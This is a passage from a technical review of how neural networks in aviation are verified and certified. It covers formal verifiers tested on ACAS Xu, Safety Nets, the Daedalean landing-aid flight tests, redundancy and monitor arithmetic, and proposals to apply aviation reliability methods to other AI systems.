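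The number of cases makes the problem difficult, since a network with 300 ReLUs has up to 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Katz and colleagues proved that the general problem is NP-complete, so every known exact method can take exponentially long on some networks. A practical solver has to avoid most of the case splits.

One way to do this is to use sloping lines as limits. For x between −1 and 1, max(0, x) never rises above (x + 1)/2, and max(0, −x) never rises above (1 − x)/2. Adding the two gives

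y ≤ (x + 1)/2 + (1 − x)/2 = 1

The x cancels out, which proves the property without any split. The best current verifiers compute such lines for every neuron on a graphics processor and split only where the lines are too loose.

### ACAS Xu and the first proofs

ACAS Xu, the collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, has been the standard test for verifiers since 2017. Its designers compute in advance the best manoeuvre for a huge number of encounters and store the results in a table. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) reports that the raw results occupy hundreds of gigabytes. Even a horizontal table reduced about 180-fold exceeds 2 gigabytes, while a current flight management computer from GE Aerospace has 512 megabytes of memory.

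Researchers therefore trained 45 networks to reproduce the table in less than 3 megabytes. Each network takes five numbers: the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds. It scores five possible advisories: "clear of conflict" and a weak or strong turn to either side. It has 300 ReLUs in six hidden layers, and about 13,000 parameters.

A network might match the table at every point engineers test and still give dangerous advice between those points. Earlier certification work on the system used 1.5 million simulated encounters, which can't rule this out.

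Reluplex, the solver that Katz and colleagues built, searches for a counterexample. It gives every neuron a trial value, lets some of these values contradict each other, then repairs the contradictions one at a time. To check whether any x between 0 and 1 makes the small network's output at least 0.5, it sets y to 0.5, adjusts h₁ to match and then adjusts x, finding x = 0.5 without splitting. On the ACAS Xu networks, it split a ReLU only after repairing it five times. Splitting about a tenth of the ReLUs was often enough to settle the rest.

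The table shows some of the results. A lower score means a better advisory.

| Property | Networks | Result | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| If the intruder is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a threshold | 45 | Proved for 41, timed out on 4 | 110 hours for the 41 proofs |
| If the intruder is directly ahead, the advice is never "clear of conflict" (one of two versions) | 42 | Proved | 7.8 hours |
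| If the intruder is near and approaching from the left, the advice is "strong right" | 1 | Proved | 5.4 hours |
| If vertical separation is large, the advice is never a strong turn | 1 | Timed out | – |
| If vertical separation is large and the last advice was "weak left", the advice is that or "clear of conflict" | 1 | Violated | 11 hours |

The violation was an input on which the network disagreed with the original table. Simulations had already revealed the discrepancy, and the developers planned to retrain the network.

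Katz and colleagues also checked one network for worst-case local robustness at five input points. At one point, Reluplex took four hours to prove that no perturbation up to ε = 0.1 changed the advice. At another, it took 24 seconds to find a perturbation within 0.05 that changed the advice, and about ten minutes to prove that none within 0.025 did.

### Faster verifiers and larger networks

Verifiers have become thousands of times faster since then. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on a contest that included the same ten ACAS Xu properties, divided into 186 checks with a limit of 116 seconds each. Three tools, α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck and PyRAT, settled all 186, including the five on which Reluplex had timed out. They proved that the property held in 139 checks and found violations in the other 47.

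The first 45 checks in the published results appear to test the first property in the table above. PyRAT proved each one in 1.1 to 2.8 seconds, while Reluplex took an average of 2.7 hours per proof for that property. Better hardware accounts for some of the speedup.

The competition also included much larger networks. The table shows how many checks the overall winner, α,β-CROWN, settled within the time limits.

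| Network | Parameters | Settled by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|
| Predictor of an aircraft part's remaining life, from Collins Aerospace | 60,000 to 262,000 | 62 of 62 |
| Controller that taxis an aircraft using simulated camera images | 203,000 | 60 of 60 |
| VGGNet16, a classifier of large photographs | 138 million | 18 of 18 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 123 of 200 |
| Image classifiers trained to make proofs easier | Not stated | 38 of 60 |

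The number of parameters is a poor guide to difficulty. The number of ReLUs or other nonlinear steps that could behave in more than one way within the region matters more, and some of the VGGNet16 checks change only a single pixel. The last two sets were also designed to be hard. The transformer set leaves out images that a simple method could prove, and the other includes checks on which α,β-CROWN had already failed in 1,000 seconds.

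Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer checks, 77 more than the winner. These proofs may all be correct, but this benchmark was unlikely to expose a false one because its designers had removed nearly all the images with known counterexamples. ACT gave ten wrong answers on other benchmarks.

### From a proof to a failure probability

A proof establishes that the error probability is zero inside the region. For a safety assessment, this means that

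P(error) ≤ P(the input falls outside the proved region)

If noise on each of ACAS Xu's five inputs follows a bell curve and the proved region extends six standard deviations either way, the chance that at least one input falls outside the region is about 5 × 2 × 10⁻⁹, or 10⁻⁸ per reading. As with RoMA, this result relies on the tail of a bell curve, but here the curve describes the sensor's noise, which engineers can measure without the network, rather than the network's response to that noise.

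Images are much harder to cover with a proof. For all 3,072 values of a small colour image to stay inside the region with a probability of 1 − 10⁻⁹, the region must extend about 7.3 standard deviations of the noise. One of the competition's networks, trained specifically to make proofs possible, labels 57% of such images correctly. With up to 1,000 seconds per image, α,β-CROWN could prove that 35% of the images keep their correct label under changes of up to eight steps on the 0–255 brightness scale. Such a proof covers noise with a standard deviation of about 1.1 steps (8 ÷ 7.3), which a person would hardly notice. Almost two-thirds of the images therefore lack a correct answer with a proof that covers even this faint noise.

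The network probably withstands such noise on many more images, since random noise rarely points in the worst direction. A proof must still cover that direction. Exact Count instead measures what share of the region is unsafe, but it is far slower.

### Safety Nets

A Safety Net corrects the errors that a verifier finds, without retraining the network. An exact table stores every input that the network gets wrong, along with the right answer. In operation, the computer checks the table first and uses the network only if the input is not there.

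Christensen and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center built Safety Nets for two simplified, open-source collision-avoidance systems. HCAS advises turns, and VCAS advises climbs and descents. Each system works on a grid of possible encounters, with 53,792 points for each HCAS network and 4,053,465 for each VCAS network. They ran every network on every point of its grid and stored each disagreement with the original table.

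They tried three activation functions, two to seven hidden layers, and 25 to 200 neurons per layer, training each combination five times. ReLU networks with three to five layers of 50 to 100 neurons generally needed the smallest tables. Training the networks to pick only the best advisory also worked better than training them to reproduce all the scores.

| | HCAS | VCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 40, each with 3 hidden layers of 100 neurons | 9, each with 5 hidden layers of 100 neurons |
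| Grid points the networks get right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Size of the networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Size of the exact table | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |
| Total size | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |

Together, the networks and the table give the right advisory at every grid point. Each answer takes 20 to 46 microseconds on a workstation CPU, and the system needs only one answer per second.

The savings in memory are less convincing. Christensen and colleagues compare their totals with the 4 GiB that a full ACAS X table needs, but HCAS and VCAS cover far fewer situations. Both Safety Nets are larger than a plain table of the same advisories, which at one byte per grid point would take about 2 MiB for HCAS and 35 MiB for VCAS. The researchers estimate that a more compact format would reduce VCAS to about 20 MiB. Compression would matter more for the full ACAS Xu, which they estimate would need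 about 1.2 billion grid points per network. They did not build a Safety Net of that size.

The argument for certification does not depend on the savings. Christensen and colleagues match the method to eleven of EASA's objectives in Issue 02, including these:

- **Generalisation bounds:** the gap between known and new data is zero, because the developers have checked every allowed input. EASA concedes that the usual statistical bounds are often too loose.
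- **Verification against requirements:** the original table is the requirement, and the check covers all of it.
- **Stability and robustness:** the grid includes the edge and corner cases, so they need no separate tests.

The first two arguments are strong, and the third is weaker. HCAS's grid has a point every 9 degrees of bearing, and the system rounds each encounter to the nearest point, so it can place an intruder up to 4.5 degrees from its true bearing. The original table instead blends the scores of neighbouring points. If a noisy sensor reports the wrong bearing, the Safety Net gives the correct advice for that bearing rather than for the true one. The researchers also devised the mapping themselves. Since they say that a wrong advisory could be catastrophic, EASA's present limit of level C could still rule the system out.

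An earlier Safety Net for ACAS Xu did cover the space between grid points. Its developers divided the inputs into 304,000 boxes, used verifiers to check the network's advice throughout each box, and stored the boxes they could not verify. They kept the number of boxes manageable by fixing both aircraft's speeds and the time until they lose vertical separation.

Both versions need a list of all the inputs, or boxes of inputs, and a correct answer for each. There are 256³⁰⁷², or about 10⁷³⁹⁸, possible colour images of 32 by 32 pixels with 256 brightness levels per colour channel. No computer could go through them all, and there is no table of which ones show a runway.

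### Faulty weights and activations

Verifiers can also treat the weights as uncertain. *NNV3* (2026) describes ModelStar, a method that bounds a network's outputs when the inputs vary and each weight can lie anywhere within an interval. It currently works for fully connected layers and the two-dimensional convolutional layers common in image networks. In the two-neuron network, if the weights on x can each drift by up to 10%, y is at most 1.1, which is still below 1.5.

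Intervals work well for small changes, such as the rounding that happens when engineers convert a network to a more compact number format. They are much less useful for bit flips, which can turn a weight of 0.5 into 1.7 × 10³⁸. An interval wide enough to include that value would allow almost any output.

For 8-bit weights, a verifier could instead check each possible bit flip separately. An 8-bit version of one ACAS Xu network would have about 13,000 weights × 8 bits = 104,000 possible single flips. At two seconds per check, proving one property for all of them would take about 58 hours. VGGNet16 would have 1.1 billion possible flips, so this method is practical only for small networks. *Verification of Bit-Flip Attacks against Quantized Neural Networks* (2025) applies formal verification to flips in networks that use compact number formats like this one.

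A fault can also corrupt an activation during the calculation. Suppose the computer rejects any value of h₁ more than 10% above its normal maximum of 1, as in the range check that Li and colleagues tested. A corrupted h₁ can still reach 1.1. If x is −1, then h₂ is 1 and y can reach 2.1, which is above the limit of 1.5, so the range check is not enough in this case.

All these checks assume a particular set of faults. A proof about single flipped weights does not cover a fault that corrupts 32 results at once, as happened in graphics processors exposed to neutron beams.

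### Proofs about the whole control loop

Reluplex proved facts about single advisories, but not that an aircraft following them would avoid a collision. Avoiding one also depends on how the aircraft moves, how quickly it responds and what the other aircraft does.

To cover the whole loop, a verifier starts with a set of possible positions and speeds. It works out every advisory the network might give, calculates where the aircraft could be one step later, and repeats the process with the new, usually larger set. If no set includes a collision, the loop is safe for the period covered. Christensen and colleagues cite earlier work that used this method to prove collision avoidance for versions of HCAS and VCAS.

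Small inaccuracies build up from step to step. If each one-second step made the set 5% too wide, after 40 seconds it would be about seven times as wide as it should be, and might include collisions that could never happen.

Engineers can also prove that an aircraft will settle back to its intended state without following its motion step by step. To do this, they find a quantity, similar to energy, that falls whenever the controller acts. One set of 80 competition checks concerned such a quantity for a small drone. α,β-CROWN proved 68 of them and found violations of the other 12. But the drone's motion was represented by a small network trained to approximate the real equations, so whether the proofs hold for the real equations depends on how accurate that approximation is.

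### Deciding what to prove

A verifier checks a network against a property that somebody has written, and that property can be wrong. One of the original ACAS Xu properties stated that "clear of conflict" should never be the worst option when the intruder is distant and much slower. Reluplex found violations in 35 networks, but the behaviour later turned out to be acceptable because the networks strongly favour repeating their previous advice.

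The inputs to ACAS Xu have a physical meaning, but nobody can define "runway" in terms of pixels. For cameras, engineers therefore usually settle for proving local robustness, which means only that the label stays the same for images close to a given photograph. Such proofs can replace tests on noisy copies of that photograph, but not tests on photographs of new scenes.

Some useful properties don't need such a definition. Collins Aerospace, for example, checks that its predictions of remaining life move in a consistent direction when sensor readings shift. A new file format adopted for the 2026 competition lets engineers write properties that compare several networks, or several runs of the same network.

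### Rain, glare and moving cameras

The set of images in which every pixel value may change by up to ε describes weather poorly. It includes many patterns that no camera would produce, which makes the proof needlessly hard. It also leaves out a raindrop that changes 50 pixels by half the brightness range.

Researchers' main approach is to describe the disturbance with a few physical or learned quantities and prove the property for all their values. For example, if engineers know the pattern g that glare adds to an image x₀, they can write the disturbed image as x₀ + t × g, where t is the strength of the glare. The verifier then handles one uncertain number instead of 3,072. Real glare changes shape as the aircraft moves, so one pattern would not be enough.

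The competition included several attempts at this. One set of 100 checks covered camera movement in a room, and α,β-CROWN settled 99 of them, but the movements were tiny, on the order of a hundredth of a millimetre or 0.00025 degrees. In another set, a generative network produced slanted versions of handwritten digits, and six tools settled all 72 checks. The taxiing controller in the table above also uses a generator, which turns the aircraft's position, its heading and two numbers describing the surroundings into a camera image.

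A proof that uses an image generator covers every image the generator can produce. If the generator's training pictures contained no rain, it probably can't produce images of rain, and then the proof provides no evidence about landing in rain.

### Rounding errors and wrong proofs

Most proofs treat a network as a function of real numbers, but an aircraft computer rounds every result. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 gives 0, because the first addition rounds away the 1. Doing the subtraction first gives 1. Two computers that add the same numbers in different orders can therefore produce different scores, which can change the network's answer when two labels are nearly tied.

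The verifier's own arithmetic also has rounding errors. Reluplex checked its accumulated error every 5,000 steps and corrected its working values if the error exceeded 10⁻⁶, but Katz and colleagues admit that this does not guarantee a correct result. In the 2026 competition, a counterexample counted in full only if it broke the property when the organisers ran the network on a fixed reference system. If it came within 10⁻⁴ of breaking the property, they neither penalised it nor used it to overturn another tool's proof. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that no such rule can settle the closest cases for every computer.

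Engineers can allow for rounding by proving a larger margin than they would otherwise need. If rounding can change each score by at most 10⁻⁴, a proof that the right label wins by more than 2 × 10⁻⁴ ensures that it still wins on the real computer. The verifier can also account for rounding itself, as PyRAT does when it runs on an ordinary processor. A Safety Net largely avoids the problem if engineers check every grid point on the aircraft's own computer.

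Verifiers also contain ordinary bugs. Eight of the 13 tools in the competition gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, gave 94 such answers, mostly on networks with only about 4,000 parameters. α,β-CROWN gave one, and 3,164 correct answers. Vibecheck, which two developers built in two months with an AI coding tool, gave none, and 3,108 correct answers. By the zero-failure rule, though, that record shows only that fewer than about 1 in 675 of its answers are wrong, and the organisers may have missed some false proofs.

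Researchers are therefore working on verifiers that write out each proof in a form a separate program can check. That program can be much simpler than the verifier, so an assessor would have far less code to trust. The competition's organisers hope to require such proofs eventually.

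## Trial certifications, redundancy and monitors

A proof about a network does not cover the camera that feeds it, the database it relies on or the software that uses its answers. Several teams have therefore taken whole systems through a certification process, mostly on paper, though one system also flew. Most of these teams did not expect the network to be reliable enough on its own, so they surrounded it with conventional software that rejects unsuitable images, smooths the output, compares two answers or switches to a simpler alternative.

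### Daedalean's work with EASA and the FAA

Daedalean took part in three of these projects. From July 2019 to March 2020, the company and EASA studied a camera-based landing aid and developed the W-shaped process. EASA called the result a first major step, and noted that it relied on certain assumptions and one specific use case.

Their next study, from July 2020 to May 2021, was about a system that spots other aircraft, including those that carry no compatible equipment. In *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II*, Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues (2024) consider one version that advises the pilot and another that feeds a fully autonomous flight computer. The network examines square tiles cut from each image, and a conventional tracker links detections of the same aircraft over time. One such network labelled a traffic cone as a helicopter, and its training images included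 a helicopter whose rotor rests on a roughly cone-shaped part.

The FAA's project with Daedalean, from September 2020 to September 2021, produced the fullest account of a complete system. Balduzzi, Ferrari Bravo and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Network Based Runway Landing Guidance for General Aviation Autoland*, describe a landing aid for small aircraft in daylight and good visibility. It works in five steps:

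1. A camera takes six 12-megapixel images a second.
2. One network looks for runways, and a conventional tracker follows them from image to image.
3. Another network examines a crop of 128 by 128 pixels around the chosen runway and estimates six numbers that describe its outline.
4. Ordinary geometry combines these numbers with the runway's width, taken from a database, to give the aircraft's position and orientation.
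5. A filter smooths the result over time.

If the system advises a pilot, wrong guidance without a warning is a major failure condition, so the guidance and monitoring functions need level C. If it lands the aircraft by itself, the same error could cause a crash, so both functions need level A. Balduzzi and colleagues assign runway detection only level D in both cases. This is hard to reconcile with their fault tree, which lists locking on to the wrong object as a cause of wrong guidance.

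### Flight tests in Florida

Daedalean flew a prototype on a Cessna 182 on 31 March 2021, with FAA staff on board. The two flights included 18 approaches, some to runways that were not in the training data. The only reference for the aircraft's true position was GPS, with an assumed error of 10 metres. On the first approach, the system found the runway at 1.9 nautical miles and stayed within 0.3 degrees of the GPS track most of the way.

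Balduzzi and colleagues conclude that the system performed well and that they understood its failures, which were quite varied:

- In sharp turns it lost the runway for a few seconds, because the prototype's computer could search for runways only every 1.4 seconds.
- On two approaches, a parallel runway came into view first and the system never settled on the right one. Its uncertainty estimate was very high, so it gave no guidance.
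- Between airports, it briefly tracked a river with two bridges as if it were a runway.
- On one approach it tracked an area outside the runway and gave wrong guidance.
- At dusk, it failed to find a runway that the FAA's pilots could see.

The out-of-distribution detector was unfinished and switched off during the flights. Balduzzi and colleagues report that a later version easily recognises the case in which the prototype gave wrong guidance.

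Another error came from the database, not the networks. It listed a slightly wrong runway width, which made the estimated distance and height wrong too. A single camera can't tell a narrow runway nearby from a wide one further away, so these estimates are off by the same percentage as the width. If the database listed a 30-metre runway as 28 metres wide, the system would place an aircraft one nautical mile from the runway about 120 metres too close to it, even with perfect networks.

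The data were also too sparse for a safety case, as the team acknowledges. When they divided the range of possible positions into 1,000 cells, about 300 contained no images. To illustrate a generalisation bound, they left out one runway with biased errors and assumed that a million test images would give the same results as their much smaller set. They estimate that collecting a million images would take 46 hours of flying with a runway in view, and that 20 people would need six weeks to label them. At 80 knots, 46 hours is only about 2,200 approaches. By the zero-failure rule, completing all of them without a failure would show that fewer than about 1 approach in 470 goes wrong.

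The bound assumes that the errors follow a bell curve. Balduzzi and colleagues found that the errors departed from the curve mostly at the extremes, which matter most for rare failures. Typical errors were 51% to 73% as large as the network predicted, so it usually overestimated its errors.

### Filtering errors that last for seconds

Daedalean's system uses a Kalman filter, a standard method that predicts the aircraft's position from its earlier motion and then adjusts the prediction towards the new measurement. The filter gives less weight to measurements that the network marks as uncertain. In simulations of two approaches, with 20 runs each, the filter removed most of the noise and left no large outliers.

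The simulations drew a new error for every image, but real errors persist from one image to the next. Balduzzi and colleagues found that, on approaches in the training data, errors in the runway's outline stayed correlated for about three seconds, or roughly 18 images. Averaging 12 images taken over two seconds would cut independent errors by a factor of about 3.5 but would hardly reduce errors that last three seconds.

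Persistence matters even more for the tracker, which drops a runway after a set number of consecutive misses. If the network misses the runway in 10% of images and the misses are independent, the chance of losing it during a five-minute track of 1,800 images is about

- 1.6% if the tracker gives up after five misses
- 1.6 × 10⁻⁷ if it gives up after ten.

Suppose the network still misses 10% of images, but each miss has a 90% chance of being followed by another. The track would contain about 18 runs of misses, and 39% of those runs would last ten images or more, so the system would lose the runway about seven times in five minutes.

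### Checking the input

The simplest input checks measure properties of the whole image. Cima and colleagues suggest brightness, contrast and entropy, which indicates how much texture the image contains. They warn against relying on software that corrects images automatically. Such software can give a very dark image normal brightness, but it can't restore detail the camera never recorded.

An out-of-distribution detector checks for subtler differences from the training data. One type uses an autoencoder, a network trained to compress its input to a few numbers and rebuild the input from them. It does this well for familiar inputs, so a large difference between the input and the rebuilt version suggests that the input is unfamiliar. Luettig and colleagues put an autoencoder in front of ADIMA's classifier to reject devices that are not lamps. However, a lamp that the system wrongly rejects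 stays dark. If every emergency light went dark for the same reason, the condition would be hazardous, so Luettig and colleagues conclude that parts of the system need dissimilar backups.

Daedalean tested its detector on things that the runway finder had mistaken for runways in flight. At the chosen threshold, the published precision is 98.6% and the recall is 96.4%. The recall must be the share of good images accepted, rather than the share of bad images caught, because it rises as the threshold becomes more permissive. The precision therefore means that 1.4% of the accepted images were bad.

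A safety assessment instead needs the share of bad images that the detector misses, which depends on the mix of good and bad images in the test set. The detector missed 1.4% of the bad images when the set had equal numbers of each, and 14% when it had ten good images for every bad one.

### A dissimilar second network

Dmitriev, Schumann and colleagues (2023), in *Runway Sign Classifier*, tried to reach level C with two networks. Their system reads airport signs in camera images and could warn the crew, or brake, if the aircraft is about to cross a holding position without permission. An earlier version with one network had met the objectives for level D.

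The system uses two networks designed to be as different as possible. The first is a YOLOv2 built in MATLAB and trained on images from the FlightGear simulator, and the second is a Faster R-CNN built in Python and trained on images from X-Plane. Different people developed them, and the requirements also call for different hardware. A monitor forwards the first network's answer only if both networks detect the same sign in roughly the same place.

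The monitor compares positions by dividing the area where the two boxes overlap by the total area they cover, and it rejects the answer if this ratio is below 0.32. The ratio averaged 0.66. The published standard deviation of 0.54 is impossible for a ratio between 0 and 1 with that average, but the fitted curve implies that it is about 0.15 and that the monitor would reject roughly 2% of answers because of position. Dmitriev and colleagues chose the threshold to keep the system available more than 95% of the time, so we can infer little from it about how many errors the monitor catches.

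The Faster R-CNN reached an average precision of 100% on its test set. But a table of one dataset lists only 552 images, 48 of them with snow. Even if a network got 48 independent snow scenes right, its error rate in snow could still be about 9%.

The team examined 23 software objectives for level C. They met 14 directly and 4 by testing the network rather than the final code. They used the second network and the monitor to justify the other 5, which include tracing the design to requirements and showing test coverage. The same argument also lets the team develop each network to level D while claiming level C for the system as a whole. EASA's later guidance may not allow this, because it requires every item in a learned component to keep the component's full level.

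The argument depends on how often both networks make the same mistake, which Dmitriev and colleagues did not measure. The networks share one forward-facing camera, so a scratched lens would affect both.

### The arithmetic of redundancy

Suppose each of two channels fails with probability p, and a fraction β of those failures has a cause that affects both. Then

P(both fail) = βp + ((1 − β)p)²

With p = 10⁻³ and β = 0.1, the first term is 10⁻⁴ and the second is 8.1 × 10⁻⁷. The tenth of failures that have a shared cause therefore contributes more than 100 times as much as independent failures that happen to coincide. The table also shows what a third channel would add if shared causes affect all three.

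| Share of failures with a common cause | Both of two channels fail | All of three channels fail |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁹ |
| 1% | 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 10% | 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 50% | 5.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 5.0 × 10⁻⁴ |

If common causes account for even 1% of failures, a third channel adds almost no protection, so an engineer would do better to look for the shared cause.

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) is the best-known test of independence. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a missile-defence program from the same specification, without working together. The researchers ran each version on a million test cases. Different programmers had found the same parts of the problem difficult, so at least two versions failed on 1,255 of the cases, about ten times as many as expected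 if the versions had failed independently.

Neural networks share errors too. *Beyond accuracy* (Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann, 2020) compared which images people and image networks get wrong. The networks' errors were very consistent with one another, whatever their architecture, but overlapped with people's errors little more than chance would predict. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that, on one set of questions, two models gave the same answer 60% of the time when both were wrong, and a monitor that compares answers would accept those shared errors.

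These results suggest that using a different architecture is not enough, and that a person may be a better second channel than another network. However, they don't give a value of β for runway signs, and Dmitriev and colleagues were more careful than most to keep their training data separate.

### A monitor and a simple fallback

Instead of a second network, designers can use a fallback that does less but is easier to trust. ASTM F3269, a standard first written for unmanned aircraft, describes a four-part arrangement. A complex function, such as a neural network, normally controls the aircraft. A safety monitor checks for danger, and a switch can hand control to a recovery function, which restores a safe state. If developers build the monitor, switch and recovery function to a high standard, the complex function does not have to meet it. In one example from ASTM F3269, the complex function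 is a human pilot, and the recovery function prevents the aircraft from flying into terrain.

Cima and colleagues describe a taxiing system built this way, in which a network steers along the centre line. The monitor can stop the aircraft if GPS and inertial sensors place it too far to one side, if a conventional vision program's output conflicts with the network's, or if an autoencoder flags the image as unfamiliar. The developers did not trust the autoencoder enough to rely on it for safety.

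A taxiing aircraft can recover simply by stopping, but this isn't always safe, because it may stop on a runway in use. An aircraft in the air can't stop, but it can break off the landing and climb, provided it has another way to land. EASA does not recognise F3269 as an acceptable means of compliance.

### A budget for a landing aid

The pieces can be combined into an estimate for one approach. Suppose an airliner uses an aid like Daedalean's to advise the pilot in good visibility. For an accident, the guidance must be badly wrong after filtering, the monitor must accept it and the pilot must fail to correct it:

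P(accident) = P(wrong guidance) × P(monitor misses it) × P(pilot fails to correct it)

Each of the last two probabilities is conditional on the earlier failures. *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (2023) offers a starting point for the first. It describes a runway detector intended for level C, with an allowed failure probability of 10⁻⁴ per approach.

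| Term | Value | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong guidance, per approach | 10⁻⁴ | A design target, not a measurement |
| Monitor misses it | 0.1 | Assumed |
| Pilot fails to correct it | 0.01 | Assumed |
| Accident, per approach | 10⁻⁷ | Product |

None of these values is measured, but the first term can be estimated from the Florida flights, where the prototype tracked the wrong place on one of 18 approaches (5.6%). With so few approaches, the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.1% to 27%, and some of the approaches were deliberate stress tests. With 5.6% in the first row, the product is 5.6 × 10⁻⁵.

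Whether 10⁻⁷ is acceptable depends on how the assessor treats the pilot. Balduzzi and colleagues class silent wrong guidance as major because they expect the pilot to look out of the window and correct it. If the assessor agrees, the pilot is already counted in the classification, so only the first two terms apply, and their product of 10⁻⁵ is just at the limit for a major condition. An assessor who doubts that the pilot would correct the guidance would treat the accident as catastrophic, and the full product is a hundred times the 10⁻⁹ limit for that class.

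The terms may also share causes. Suppose that low sun is behind a tenth of the network's errors, and that in low sun the monitor misses half of them and the pilot fails to correct a fifth of those. Glare alone then contributes

10⁻⁴ × 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 10⁻⁶ accidents per approach,

ten times the original total. Other conditions affect the pilot and the camera differently. At dusk in Florida, the pilots could still see the runway after the system had lost it.

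### Can anyone validate the monitor?

Cima and colleagues object that recognising danger may take "a system as complex as the one to be monitored". For example, a monitor that had to detect vehicles on the runway would need to solve much the same vision problem as the network it was checking, so it would be at least as hard to certify.

One reply is that checking an answer can be much easier than producing it. Daedalean's display draws the estimated runway edges over the camera image, so a pilot can see at once whether they match the runway. If they match and the database is correct, the estimated position must be right. A conventional program can also check whether successive positions are physically possible, or compare them with GPS. Two of the three checks in the taxiing system use this kind of software, which engineers already know how to certify.

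The requirement on the monitor in the budget is also modest. If it caught 44 out of 44 independent wrong outputs, engineers could claim with 99% confidence that it misses fewer than one in ten. But at a rate of 10⁻⁴ per approach, 44 wrong outputs would take about 440,000 approaches to appear. Testers would have to produce them some other way, perhaps by damaging images or searching for failures in a simulator. Katz and colleagues used crafted attacks to test their output monitor, DEM. A miss rate measured this way would apply only to the kinds of failure the testers had thought of.

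So the reply is strongest when the monitor has its own source of information, such as GPS, and the aircraft has somewhere safe to go. It is much weaker when the monitor receives only the same image as the network.

### A level A design with no safe state

*Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026), a more recent study sponsored by the FAA, examines a hypothetical system that has no fallback and keeps an aircraft on the runway's centre line after touchdown. The system has three cameras, one on the nose and one on each wing. Each camera feeds an input filter and a network, which estimates the aircraft's distance from the centre line and its angle to that line. A conventional flight management system combines the three results.

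The researchers chose level A to make the exercise demanding, although EASA's current limit would exclude such a system. They argue for its safety using the Overarching Properties, a framework that the FAA and NASA are considering as an alternative to the usual standards. It requires a developer to establish three things:

- **Intent:** the specified behaviour is what the users actually need.
- **Correctness:** the product behaves as specified in all foreseeable operating conditions.
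- **Innocuity:** anything in the product that the specification doesn't call for has no unacceptable effect.

The network is a small public model. It was trained on 179,327 simulated images of one runway, taken from the right wing and reduced to 8 by 16 pixels. On test images, its mean squared error was between 2.7 and 3.7 in daylight and 15.7 at night. These figures add position errors to angle errors, so they can't be converted into metres. They do show that darkness is a likely common cause, since all three channels would get worse at night if they all used this network.

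Wrong steering data from the combined channels is catastrophic, and so is the loss of data from all three. An input filter that rejects a strange image therefore replaces wrong data with missing data, which is also catastrophic unless another channel still works. A pilot using Daedalean's landing aid can ignore it and look outside, but an aircraft with no pilot still needs steering data as it rolls down the runway.

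Innocuity was the hardest property to argue for, because no one can identify which parts of a network serve which requirement. Paul and colleagues also accept that requirements on the network can't rule out a wrong answer to an ordinary image it has not processed before. They rely on the flight management system to handle this problem, requiring it to announce a failure when all three channels disagree for ten cycles in a row. If a cycle took a tenth of a second, an aircraft rolling at 100 knots would cover about 50 metres before the announcement. If two channels agreed on the same wrong position, this requirement would not trigger an announcement.

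## Applying the aviation approach to machine learning outside aviation

Outside aviation, products and services that use machine learning usually have no official failure target. Several researchers want to extend aviation's methods to cars, medical devices, hiring software and general-purpose chatbots. The methods work best when a system has a stated job and its failures arise by chance. A car's braking camera roughly meets both conditions, but a public chatbot meets neither.

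### What people propose to borrow

In *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) argue that a reliability claim needs a definition of failure, a stated operating envelope and documented evidence. The envelope resembles an ODD, but it also covers the software tools the system relies on and the attackers it may face. Pan and colleagues want failures graded by severity because most failures of AI agents, which take actions through software tools, are harmless but a few are catastrophic, and an average success rate doesn't distinguish between them.

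Other proposals concern the acceptable failure probability. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) cites aviation's limit of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour alongside British nuclear limits, under which a risk of death above 10⁻⁴ per plant-year is unacceptable and one below 10⁻⁶ is broadly acceptable. It points out that the FAA, not manufacturers, sets the aviation figure. If an authority sets the limit before testing, a developer can't choose one that its system happens to meet.

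*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) supports its case for independent checks by citing the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, which killed 346 people, as a warning against relying too heavily on manufacturers to certify their own work. Levy and Perl present aviation software as a success, relying on Rushby's older statement about its crash record. That statement may still be literally true, because the 737 MAX software followed its flawed design. But it offers little reassurance to anyone relying on a certificate, because a system can pass every test when the requirement it was tested against is wrong.

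Incident reporting is useful only if it leads to changes. In air traffic control, according to *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), supervisors pass incidents to the design, safety and legal teams, and a changed system often has to run in simulation for several weeks without an incident before controllers use it. *Beyond Training* (2026) discusses Chatzipanagiotis's proposal that the EU's AI incident reporting should follow aviation in separating reports from legal liability and giving investigations to an independent body. The Qantas investigation shows the benefit of this approach. Australian investigators traced the software flaw, and Airbus then redesigned the algorithm.

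Incident reports give a failure rate only if someone also records how much the system was used, and public databases of AI incidents rarely include this. Pan and colleagues could calculate rates for self-driving cars tested in California because four companies reported their mileage as well as 479 occasions on which the cars left autonomous mode. Waymo's rate per mile appeared to fall by about 2% a month, but its events were about twice as variable as independent events would be. After allowing for this, Pan and colleagues could not distinguish the fall from no change.

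### Levy and Perl's two-stage scheme

Levy and Perl combine several of these ideas in one procedure. In the first stage, a public authority fixes the acceptable failure probability, p*, and the range of disturbances that the system must withstand. In the second, the developer runs RoMA and gRoMA on a sample of inputs to calculate an upper bound on the failure rate. The system passes if

upper bound on P(failure) ≤ p*

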